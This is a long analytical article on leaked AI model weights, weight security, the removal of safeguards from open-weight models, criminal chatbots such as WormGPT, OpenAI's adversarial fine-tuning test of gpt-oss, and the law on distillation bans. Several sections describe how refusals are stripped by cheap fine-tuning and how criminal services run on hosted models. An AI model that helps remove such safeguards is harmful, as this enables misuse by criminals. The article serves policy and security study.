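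Meta lost little from the leak of Llama 3.1 405B. A torrent of what appeared to be the model spread on 22 July 2024, a day before Meta published the official version. The files took up roughly 800 gigabytes, so few people could have done much with a one-day head start. As with Stable Diffusion two years earlier, the leak could at most have hastened a release that was already coming.

In an essay that accompanied that release, Zuckerberg used the risk of theft to argue for openness. He wrote that America's adversaries were good at espionage, that models small enough to fit on a thumb drive were easy to steal, and that most technology companies were badly placed to prevent it. He concluded that closing models would mostly deprive universities and small companies of them, while determined states would get them anyway. His argument depends on how well a developer can protect its weights, which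 other people were by then trying to determine.

### Protecting weights from theft

In May 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights* by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways an attacker might obtain weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

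| Level | Attackers that it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who take opportunities as they arise |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, store them on closely monitored systems and let fewer employees read them. They also recommended programmes against insider threats and tests by outside attackers. They did not think any developer could reach level 5 at the time, and they expected that doing so would require government help.

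Security of this kind would have done little to prevent most of the leaks in the first table. Meta had sent LLaMA to thousands of researchers and Mistral had given "miqu" to a customer, so the files were already on computers that the developers did not control. Only NovelAI is known to have suffered a break-in. The leaks therefore support structured access, which Shevlane proposed in 2022, more than they support stronger security.

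The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. NovelAI's case complicates this statement, though the two are compatible if the statement covers only leading general-purpose models, or if NovelAI's account is taken literally, since the company confirmed the theft of software and did not mention weights. In either case, the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none occurred, because a spy who copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and a company might not notice the copying or might not announce it.

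Developers had begun promising to protect model weights before the RAND report. On 21 July 2023, seven American companies pledged at the White House to protect the weights of unreleased models against theft by outsiders and insiders. One of them was Meta, which had published Llama 2 three days earlier. The pledge was compatible with publishing weights, since a company that intends to publish one model may still want to choose when to release it and to keep another model private.

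The leading developers later tied such promises to what their models could do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required stronger security for more dangerous models. The company first applied its stricter "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is designed mainly to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic does not promise that it will stop the most sophisticated state operations.

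One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, while a model's answers are small enough to reach customers within the limit. If an intruder could send out only one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, during which staff might notice. The limit slows theft but does not prevent it, and the compression that let LLaMA run on laptops would shorten the copying time.

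Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, recommending security from about level 2 to about level 4, with the highest level reserved for models that could automate AI research. It also warned that one developer's precautions are much less useful if others with similar models do not take them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, also requires stronger security controls once a model reaches a "high" level of dangerous capability.

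All three developers justify these rules mainly by what a thief could do with a more capable model, such as getting help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking. None of them bases its argument on LLaMA, "miqu" or any other past leak, though the leaks may have made the danger easier to imagine. Their stated reasons concern future models and attackers more determined than someone who shares a torrent on 4chan.

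## Copies with the safeguards removed

People who want a model that never refuses them have little need for leaked copies, because developers publish many capable models for anyone to download. Developers usually train these models to decline some requests, such as for help making a weapon. But the tendency to refuse is encoded in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites experiments in which cheap further training removed most of a model's refusals with little loss of other abilities.

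People use the word "uncensored" for three kinds of system, which raise different problems for developers:

- *Altered copies.* Somebody downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and usually posts the result online.
- *Criminal services.* Somebody sells access to a chatbot for crime under a new name. It may run on an altered copy, but it may also pass requests to another company's hosted model.
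- *Distilled models.* Somebody trains a student on a teacher's answers, and the student never acquires the teacher's safeguards.

Altered copies give developers reason to be cautious about publishing weights. Criminal services that run on hosted models would exist even if nobody published weights, so they are a reason to watch API customers more closely.

Missing safeguards are also an argument in the policy debate over distillation, but there is little direct evidence on whether distilled models lack them. The risk is plausible because a copier who collects only answers about mathematics and programming gives the student few refusals to learn from, and any filters on the teacher's API are not copied. Sokhansanj tested a small model that DeepSeek had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1. The unmodified model complied with 39% of unsafe requests, while the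 other four unmodified models averaged about 14%. This is only one model, and R1 itself may have refused few unsafe requests.

### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT went on sale in June 2023 on Hack Forums, a website popular with cybercriminals. Its seller promised an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". Krebs on Security (2023) traced it to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said that about 200 customers had paid and that the service ran on GPT-J. EleutherAI had published GPT-J in 2021. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a model that never had safeguards, so WormGPT's makers probably had none to remove.

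The programmer claimed that WormGPT differed from other chatbots because of its very large dataset, but outsiders had no evidence beyond his word. The security company SlashNext asked the chatbot for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". The test showed that WormGPT could write a good fraudulent email, but didn't show that it could do anything new. The programmer told Krebs that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI". The service shut down on the day Krebs published the story, and its makers blamed the publicity.

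Other sellers kept using the WormGPT name. In 2025 and early 2026, three security teams examined later services of this kind: Simonovich's team (*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, 2025), Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, and Google Threat Intelligence Group (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026).

| Service | Sellers' claims | Researchers' findings |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT variant, October 2024 | A new WormGPT | Simonovich: runs on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral |
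| WormGPT variant, February 2025 | A new WormGPT | Simonovich: runs on xAI's commercial model Grok, through its API |
| KawaiiGPT, July 2025 | A free, custom-built model | Unit 42: writes phishing emails and simple attack scripts |
| WormGPT 4, September 2025 | "AI without boundaries", from $50 a month | Unit 42: writes a basic file-locking script and a ransom note; underlying model unknown |
| Xanthorox | A "bespoke" AI on private computers | Google Threat Intelligence Group: runs on several outside products, including Google's Gemini |

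Simonovich identified the two underlying models by getting the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions. One chatbot's instructions were not to answer as the standard Mixtral model would. The Grok-based chatbot also named Grok when he questioned it. Chatbots are often wrong about what they are, so the instructions, which the operators presumably wrote, are better evidence than the chatbots' own descriptions.

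In Unit 42's tests, the chatbots answered criminal requests at once. Unit 42 concluded that such services let unskilled criminals carry out attacks that once took expertise, but its tests support a weaker claim. It called WormGPT 4's file-locking script rudimentary and found nothing very new in KawaiiGPT's code for moving between computers on a network. It also did not compare beginners using these services with beginners using a search engine or a free altered model. Google's researchers found that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones instead.

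Google was able to disable the accounts and projects involved in Xanthorox because the service depended on Gemini. Mistral cannot disable a copy of Mixtral on someone else's computer. But criminals still misused Grok and Gemini through hosted access.

### Counts of altered models

Most altered copies appear on Hugging Face, each in its own repository (a page that holds its files). Researchers have counted these copies in several ways.

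| Source | Period or cutoff | Number found | Downloads | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | 11,598 models | 15,461 per model on average | 69%, against 23% for safeguarded models |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | 43.1 million in total | 80%, against 19% for unmodified models |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies | Not counted | Not tested |

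Lin and colleagues began with 17,104 models, most of which they found by searching for terms such as "uncensored". They mapped which models and datasets each one came from, then trained a classifier to use those links and the written descriptions to recognise models without safeguards. Sokhansanj searched for similar keywords and used rules to filter the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

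These totals measure different things, so they cannot be compared to determine whether the number of altered models rose or fell between studies. The count by Lin and colleagues includes models that never had safeguards. Seven of the ten most-downloaded models on their list are ordinary releases from Mistral and EleutherAI, and these seven account for about 40% of all recorded downloads. The list also includes R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which may have brought in models adapted mainly for fiction.

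The download figures also need care, because one person may download the same files many times. Sokhansanj's total of 43.1 million is close to the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. His 8,608 repositories made up less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face.

A change over time within one study is better evidence of growth. 10a Labs found that people posted about 89 original altered models a month until a free tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Removing safeguards had once required specialists, but by then it took little skill.

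Two studies, using different models and prompts, each found that models without safeguards complied with the test prompts more often than models with them, by more than 45 percentage points. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 models without safeguards and 22 with them, and counted an answer as compliant if it contained no common refusal phrase. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered and 5 unmodified models on 50 prompts and had GPT-5 grade the answers. GPT-5's judgements of compliance matched his own in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

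Compliance with harmful requests is still a poor measure of a model's danger, because the instructions it gives can be wrong. Evidence about actual use is also incomplete. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended altered models and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Venice.ai, a legitimate company, commissioned an altered Mistral model and sells access to it. NPR found only anecdotal evidence of how people use such models, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used one to research explosives.

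The harm is clearer for image generators. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### OpenAI's delay and worst-case test

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, partly to stop being on the "wrong side of history", in the words of the headline of Goldman (2025), *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. The company postponed the release twice, and only the second delay was about safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the first, in June, to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*.

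In July Altman said that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, similarly said, "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI gave no new release date, but it published the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

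Developers had usually judged an open-weight model's safety by how often it refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered this measure inadequate because it covers only the version the developer releases. They pointed out that altered copies of other open models were already circulating. Their team at OpenAI therefore acted as an attacker would and trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before the company released it.

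OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then made two specialised versions, one for biology and one for hacking.

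OpenAI wanted to know whether either version reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already placed below that level, and with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

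- *Biology, compared with o3.* The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.
- *Biology, compared with open models.* It was generally the most capable. On the SecureBio tests it scored roughly three to five points above a DeepSeek model with web access.
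- *Hacking.* It scored below o3 on every test. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

OpenAI reasoned that if o3 was below "High" and the altered gpt-oss was no better overall, gpt-oss was also below "High". Its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The argument depends on OpenAI's own rating of o3, and the SecureBio results leave little margin. By then OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that their training data were limited and that better tools might have improved the model's performance.

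Outside reviewers examined the method but did not repeat the experiment. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days, so METR could hardly propose a fundamentally different test. OpenAI reported that it changed the final procedure in response to reviewers' feedback, and it published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions.

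Altered copies of other developers' models probably changed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, since the researchers cited them when explaining why refusal tests were not enough. However, OpenAI may have planned a test that went beyond refusals anyway. The copies did not change the decision to publish, which the results of that test helped to justify.

### Filtering dangerous training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Further training can easily undo a model's refusals, but to add facts the model never learned, an attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

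OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, the two did about equally well in biology.

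This result is evidence against halving biology data as a safeguard, since a model can still learn most of the subject from the remaining half. It is weaker evidence about removing the most dangerous documents altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update cites other research in which filtering made open-weight models more resistant to misuse, though it calls the available safeguards immature. Wallace and colleagues thought an attacker might gain something by restoring the filtered documents.

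Filtering can also make a model less useful, because knowledge that helps with a weapon may help with medicine too. It is likely to work better for specialised facts than for skills such as programming, which a developer can hardly leave out of a general-purpose model. OpenAI used filtering as one of several safeguards, but its case for releasing gpt-oss relied mainly on the fine-tuning test.

### Licences and hosting sites

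Developers' licences have had limited effect on how people use altered copies. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards, and at least a quarter of the open models behind them were used in breach of their licences.

Hugging Face has a content policy, but Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that the site did not screen out uncensored models in advance and intervened only when users complained. Of the uncensored models they identified, only 16.5% carried the site's warning that a model is not suitable for all audiences, and a third had also spread to at least one of five other hosting sites.

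10a Labs argued that removing the original upload of an altered model does little, because other people have usually repackaged the model in smaller files that run on home computers. Three accounts had posted 52% of these copies, so action against a few large accounts would remove far more of them. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but new accounts can take over the repackaging. The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards told NPR that he was preparing to keep the tool available if hosting sites banned altered models. He objects to a few large companies deciding what AI may say, and fears that the powerful would keep unrestricted models for themselves.

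### Added risk and total risk

A basic objection to publishing weights is that, as Altman said, they "can't be pulled back". Defenders of open release reply that risk should be judged by how much more harm people could do with the new model than with those already available. If an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face, they argue, withholding another one protects nobody. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison extra weight because OpenAI could do so little after release. They found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. They had not given the rival models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look relatively riskier than it was.

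The reply is sound for a single release but weaker for a series of them. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test and the best open model scores 60. If five developers each publish a model four points better than the last, each can truthfully say it added little risk, yet the fifth model reaches 80. Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves and wrote that developers should consider total risk as well as added risk.

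OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 to check its total risk, and with rival open models to check how much risk it added. The results apply only to gpt-oss and the models of mid-2025. According to NPR, by May 2026 the most advanced closed models were becoming good at writing code to exploit software flaws, and open-weight models were less than a year behind them. Wallace and colleagues had expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the "High" level, and developers would then need new safeguards to keep releasing them safely.

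## Scraped chatbot outputs and the terms that forbid training on them

Altered copies usually start from published weights, but people can also imitate a closed model by training another model on its answers. In March 2023 two university teams used answers from OpenAI's models to turn Meta's LLaMA into passable chatbots for a few hundred dollars each. OpenAI's terms already forbade customers to build competing models with its models' answers. OpenAI did not sue either team, and it is doubtful whether a court would have enforced the clause.

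### Alpaca and Vicuna

Willison thought LLaMA's biggest weakness was that Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. Such training requires thousands of instructions paired with good answers. Having people write them is slow and expensive, so a group at Stanford University bought them from OpenAI.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used 175 examples, written by people for an earlier project, to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model to produce more of the same kind. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then trained the smallest LLaMA model on those examples in three hours on eight processors, for less than $100.

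The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and its teacher's 89 times. The test covered requests such as writing emails and social media posts, so it is weak evidence of how Alpaca would handle harder work. Researchers soon disputed how much ability a model gains from such imitation. Alpaca also invented facts more often than its teacher. For example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

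LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) explains that the team, from Berkeley and several other universities, collected the model's training data from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, and so did not have to buy it. These were real conversations, often with several turns, and the team thought that training on them made Vicuna's answers more detailed and better organised than Alpaca's.

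The team then had GPT-4 grade five chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 out of 800 and ChatGPT scored 693. These scores are the source of the often-repeated claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was poor at judging answers about mathematics and programming.

| | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 13 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 |
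| Base model | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
| Source data | 52,000 examples from OpenAI's API | About 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT |
| Cost | Under $600 | About $300, for training only |
| Permitted use | Non-commercial research | Non-commercial |
| Published | Code, data and later a file of changes to LLaMA's weights | Code and weights, but not the conversations |
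| What followed | Stanford closed the public demo | The team developed its GPT-4 grading into a separate study |

Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for ruling out commercial use: LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to develop competing models, and Alpaca's lack of adequate safety measures. They closed the demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters. Stanford later released a "weight diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. Users needed LLaMA's weights to reconstruct Alpaca, so Stanford was not distributing Meta's weights, although by then anyone could download them by torrent.

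Other people soon published similar datasets and models, one of them openly named GPT4All. Large companies also came under suspicion. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) mentions a news report that a prominent researcher had left Google because the company trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Google denied having trained its chatbot Bard on ChatGPT data, and the researcher returned to Google a few months later.

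### The no-competing-models clause

OpenAI's ban predates Alpaca, which neither changed nor hastened it. Although the version of the terms that Henderson and Lemley quote is dated 14 March 2023, the day after Stanford announced Alpaca, Stanford's announcement already cited the ban. Nathan Lambert recalls academics worrying about the clause in 2022, which suggests that it is older still, though it is unclear when OpenAI first adopted it.

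Other developers adopted similar clauses, and Henderson and Lemley collected several of them:

| Service | Date of terms | What customers may not do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | Use outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Anthropic, consumer terms | May 2024 | "develop any products or services that compete", including AI models |
| Microsoft Copilot | July 2024 | Use the service or its data to create, train or improve any other AI service |
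| Google, Gemini API | February 2025 | "develop models that compete with the Services" |

Anthropic and Google had banned training on their chatbots' outputs by June 2023, when Business Insider ran an article accusing them and OpenAI of hypocrisy. Neither company's outputs had been used to train Alpaca or Vicuna. The most likely explanation for the bans is a commercial interest that all three developers shared, since each was selling, or preparing to sell, the answers that a copier would collect.

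The clauses vary in scope. Microsoft's does not mention competition, so read literally it covers even a harmless email-sorting tool trained on Copilot's answers. Anthropic's covers competing products of any kind. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and also found that some were much stricter than others.

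OpenAI's wording for consumers has hardly changed. Its *Europe Terms of Use* still forbid "Using Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and also forbid customers to extract outputs automatically. The terms for businesses are somewhat less strict. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), from November of that year, ban "model extraction or stealing attacks" but allow some kinds of model development. An agreement OpenAI was using in 2025 likewise bans competing models "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI therefore changed its basic rule little, if at all, in response to the imitation models of 2023.

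Few customers are likely to know about the rule. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found that all 86 AI tools they examined had terms, which most providers could change at any time. They cite an earlier study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to such terms. Those who do read them tend to be careful, like the Alpaca and Vicuna teams, which both told users that OpenAI's terms applied.

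### Licences for open-weight models

A developer that publishes its weights can put the same ban in its licence. Llama 2's licence, unlike the original LLaMA's, allowed commercial use, but it forbade companies to use the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". A company that ran a customer service chatbot on Llama 2 therefore could not train a rival model on the chatbot's answers.

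Meta dropped this ban in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 and instead required anyone who used Llama to build a new model to begin the model's name with "Llama".

Chinese developers went further. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models that April under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot used the MIT licence for Kimi K2 but added a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name.

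Some developers of open-weight models did not relax their terms. In July 2024, the month Llama 3.1 came out, Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium forbade using the model or its outputs to build other general-purpose generative models. Cohere's policy for its open-weight Aya Expanse model banned generating training data for commercial purposes.

These differences mostly follow from how each developer makes money. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models' answers, so a cheap model trained on those answers can take their customers. Meta earned its money from advertising and wanted outside developers to standardise on Llama. It also promoted the largest Llama 3.1 model as a teacher for smaller models. That model was too big for most people to run, so a ban on training with its outputs would have made it much less useful. The naming rule meant that models trained on those outputs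 would at least advertise Llama.

Developers also differ in what they can enforce. When Meta lifted the ban for a model that people download, it gave up a right it could hardly enforce. Companies that sell access can enforce their terms by closing accounts, and by 2026 they were doing so more aggressively. Rivals' more permissive licences gave Meta another reason to relax its own. There is no sign that leaks or copying caused Meta's decision.

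### Copyright in a model's answers

It is unclear whether courts would enforce these bans. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, reviewed the possible claims under American law and found all of them weak. When they published their article in 2025, no developer had sought damages or a court order over a breach of such terms. Since then, no court appears to have ruled on a clause that forbids using outputs to build competing models.

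Copyright would be a developer's best legal protection, because it binds even people who never accepted any terms. But American copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office announced that it would not register work a machine had produced without creative input from a person, and that writing a prompt would often not be enough. If a chatbot's answer has an author, it is more likely to be the user than the developer. OpenAI's terms also assign to the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. A person who copies ChatGPT's answers is therefore unlikely to infringe a copyright that belongs to OpenAI.

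A case about legal research shows how much copyright claims depend on human authorship. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a competitor that had used editorial content from its Westlaw service to train an AI search tool. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) reports that the court rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the rule that lets people copy protected work for some purposes without permission. Lawyers had written and edited the Westlaw material, so Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce. OpenAI would struggle to show human authorship of answers that GPT-4 wrote.

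Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects weights either, since an automated process produces them and they work more like a machine part than a piece of writing. If that is correct, Meta may not have held the copyright it claimed in its 2023 notices against copies of LLaMA. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up sending the notices as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested them.

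A developer could try arguing that its weights contain a compressed copy of training data that it owns. This would be dangerous for a company that is also being sued, because authors and artists make much the same claim about their own work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes conflicting decisions on this question. One court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court held that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

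### Breach of contract

Without copyright, developers have to rely mainly on contracts. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that a lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from what systems learn through training and feedback, and that companies use contracts to decide who benefits from that learning. Developers use no-competing-models clauses to try to keep that benefit for themselves.

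The contract is fairly easy to form. As Newman and Sawicki note, American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree". They are less likely to enforce terms that a site merely links to. Anthropic requires people to accept its terms when they open an account, but as of October 2024, OpenAI let people use a version of ChatGPT without logging in.

The harder problem is that federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state laws that create equivalent rights. Contract law is state law. Preemption can apply even to material that nobody owns, because Congress left some material free for everyone to copy, and a company could otherwise use its terms of service to take it back. American courts disagree about how far this goes:

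- *ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996).* A federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database. It held that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright.
- *Genius v. Google (2022).* Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim as an attempt to control copying, which is the business of copyright law.
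- *X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024).* X, formerly Twitter, sued a company that collected and resold public posts. A federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that X could not use its terms to set up "its own private copyright system" for posts that belonged to its users.

Henderson and Lemley consider the Genius case almost identical to distillation. In both, a company without a copyright in the text uses a contract to stop others from copying it and making something new from it. They expect a court in New York to reject a clause forbidding competing models for this reason, but admit that a court following the Chicago decision might enforce it.

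A developer would have some good replies. API customers promise to pay for what they use, and courts have been less willing to preempt contracts that include such a promise. Judge Alsup also distinguished X's standard terms from deals negotiated between sophisticated companies, so a clause in a negotiated agreement with a large customer may be safer from preemption than the same clause on a website. In a dispute over an agreement between two businesses, the legal publisher Fastcase has sued the AI company Alexi, claiming that it broke a data licence and misused trade secrets (Proskauer, *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, 2025). Alexi denied wrongdoing and replied that the licence was never meant to stop it from using the data for its AI product.

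Even a court willing to enforce the contract could object to the ban on competing models as a restraint on competition. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids agreements not to compete on public policy grounds. States that allow them usually require limits on their duration and geographical reach, and the AI clauses have neither. The ban is therefore more vulnerable than one on using a chatbot for fraud, which serves a public interest.

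The other weakness is that contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Stanford's researchers bought their examples from OpenAI, so they had accepted its terms. The Vicuna team took conversations from ShareGPT, a third party's website. The team had probably accepted OpenAI's terms too, since it used GPT-4 as a grader, but somebody who had only the ShareGPT conversations would have had no contract to break. OpenAI could try suing the people who posted the conversations, but those people had not trained anything, and developers generally do not forbid users to share a chatbot's answers.

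Finally, a developer that won would have to prove its losses. Stanford paid OpenAI almost $500 for the Alpaca data, and OpenAI would struggle to name a customer who left ChatGPT for a research model with no commercial licence. A developer that lost business to a strong commercial rival would have a better case for damages, but it would still have to show how much of the rival's success came from the answers of the developer's model.

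### Trade secrets and computer-misuse law

Trade secret law protects a company against theft and breach of confidence, but lets competitors buy a product and work out how it was made. Federal law expressly permits such reverse engineering. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), on the use of AI to analyse software, adds that reverse engineering remains lawful however easy the work or sophisticated the tools, unless it involves some other legal violation. Henderson and Lemley are unsure whether training on a model's answers counts as reverse engineering, but they doubt that standard terms of service could turn a lawful method into theft.

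Stolen weights would be a much better basis for a claim, since the thief would have taken the secret itself, but the developer would still need evidence against the company that benefited. xAI, for example, sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees and encouraging them to take confidential information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in February because xAI did "not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", though she allowed xAI to amend its complaint. The case did not involve distillation, but a developer that found suspicious accounts would face a similar problem in tying them to a rival.

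The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, once looked more useful to developers because some courts had held that people broke it whenever they used a website in a way its owner had forbidden. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that a person with lawful access to a computer does not break the Act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a valid account who asks ordinary questions therefore does not break it, even if the answers are used to train a rival model.

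Using false accounts may increase the legal risk. Henderson and Lemley expect claims to be stronger when somebody has bypassed a login system, which is more like breaking in than misusing lawful access. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts, which is closer to bypassing a login. If the accusation is true, those companies took a greater legal risk than Stanford did, because of the deception rather than because they trained a model on the answers.

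Developers could also turn to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. One serious obstacle is that chatbot answers probably have no copyright. A recent ruling may have added another. Sookman reports in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that in December 2025 a New York judge ruled that a company does not bypass a lock when it ignores robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away. OpenAI won that point as a defendant, but a copier could cite it against any developer whose barrier is only a request.

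"Mirage" is a fair description of the ban on competing models, in that a court would probably not enforce it. In practice, the terms still have some force. A developer can close an account without going to court, and a large company may obey a doubtful clause to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies have threatened researchers with their terms over unwelcome results. The terms therefore probably restrain universities and established companies more than they do a determined copier abroad.

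### The charge of inconsistency

Developers that forbid training on their outputs trained their own models on other people's work, mostly without permission. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in this. Many people online made the same point when Anthropic accused the Chinese companies. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement was about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 books.

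More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright were pending in July 2026. In one, writers including the journalist John Carreyrou accused six AI companies of training on pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) quotes xAI's reply, "Legacy Media Lies", and a statement from Perplexity that it does not index books.

The developers' main answer is that training a model on existing works so it can create new ones is fair use and does not require permission. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco agreed that Anthropic's training was fair use. Two days later another judge there ruled for Meta, but only because the authors suing it had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. He warned that training on copyrighted work without permission would be unlawful in "many circumstances" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

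Fair use does not fully answer the charge. A developer can say that it had a legal right to copy public web pages, whereas its customers broke a promise, but websites have terms too. Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* covers lawsuits alleging that the three companies took videos despite YouTube's explicit ban on scraping. If the allegations are true, the companies did to YouTube roughly what OpenAI forbids its customers to do.

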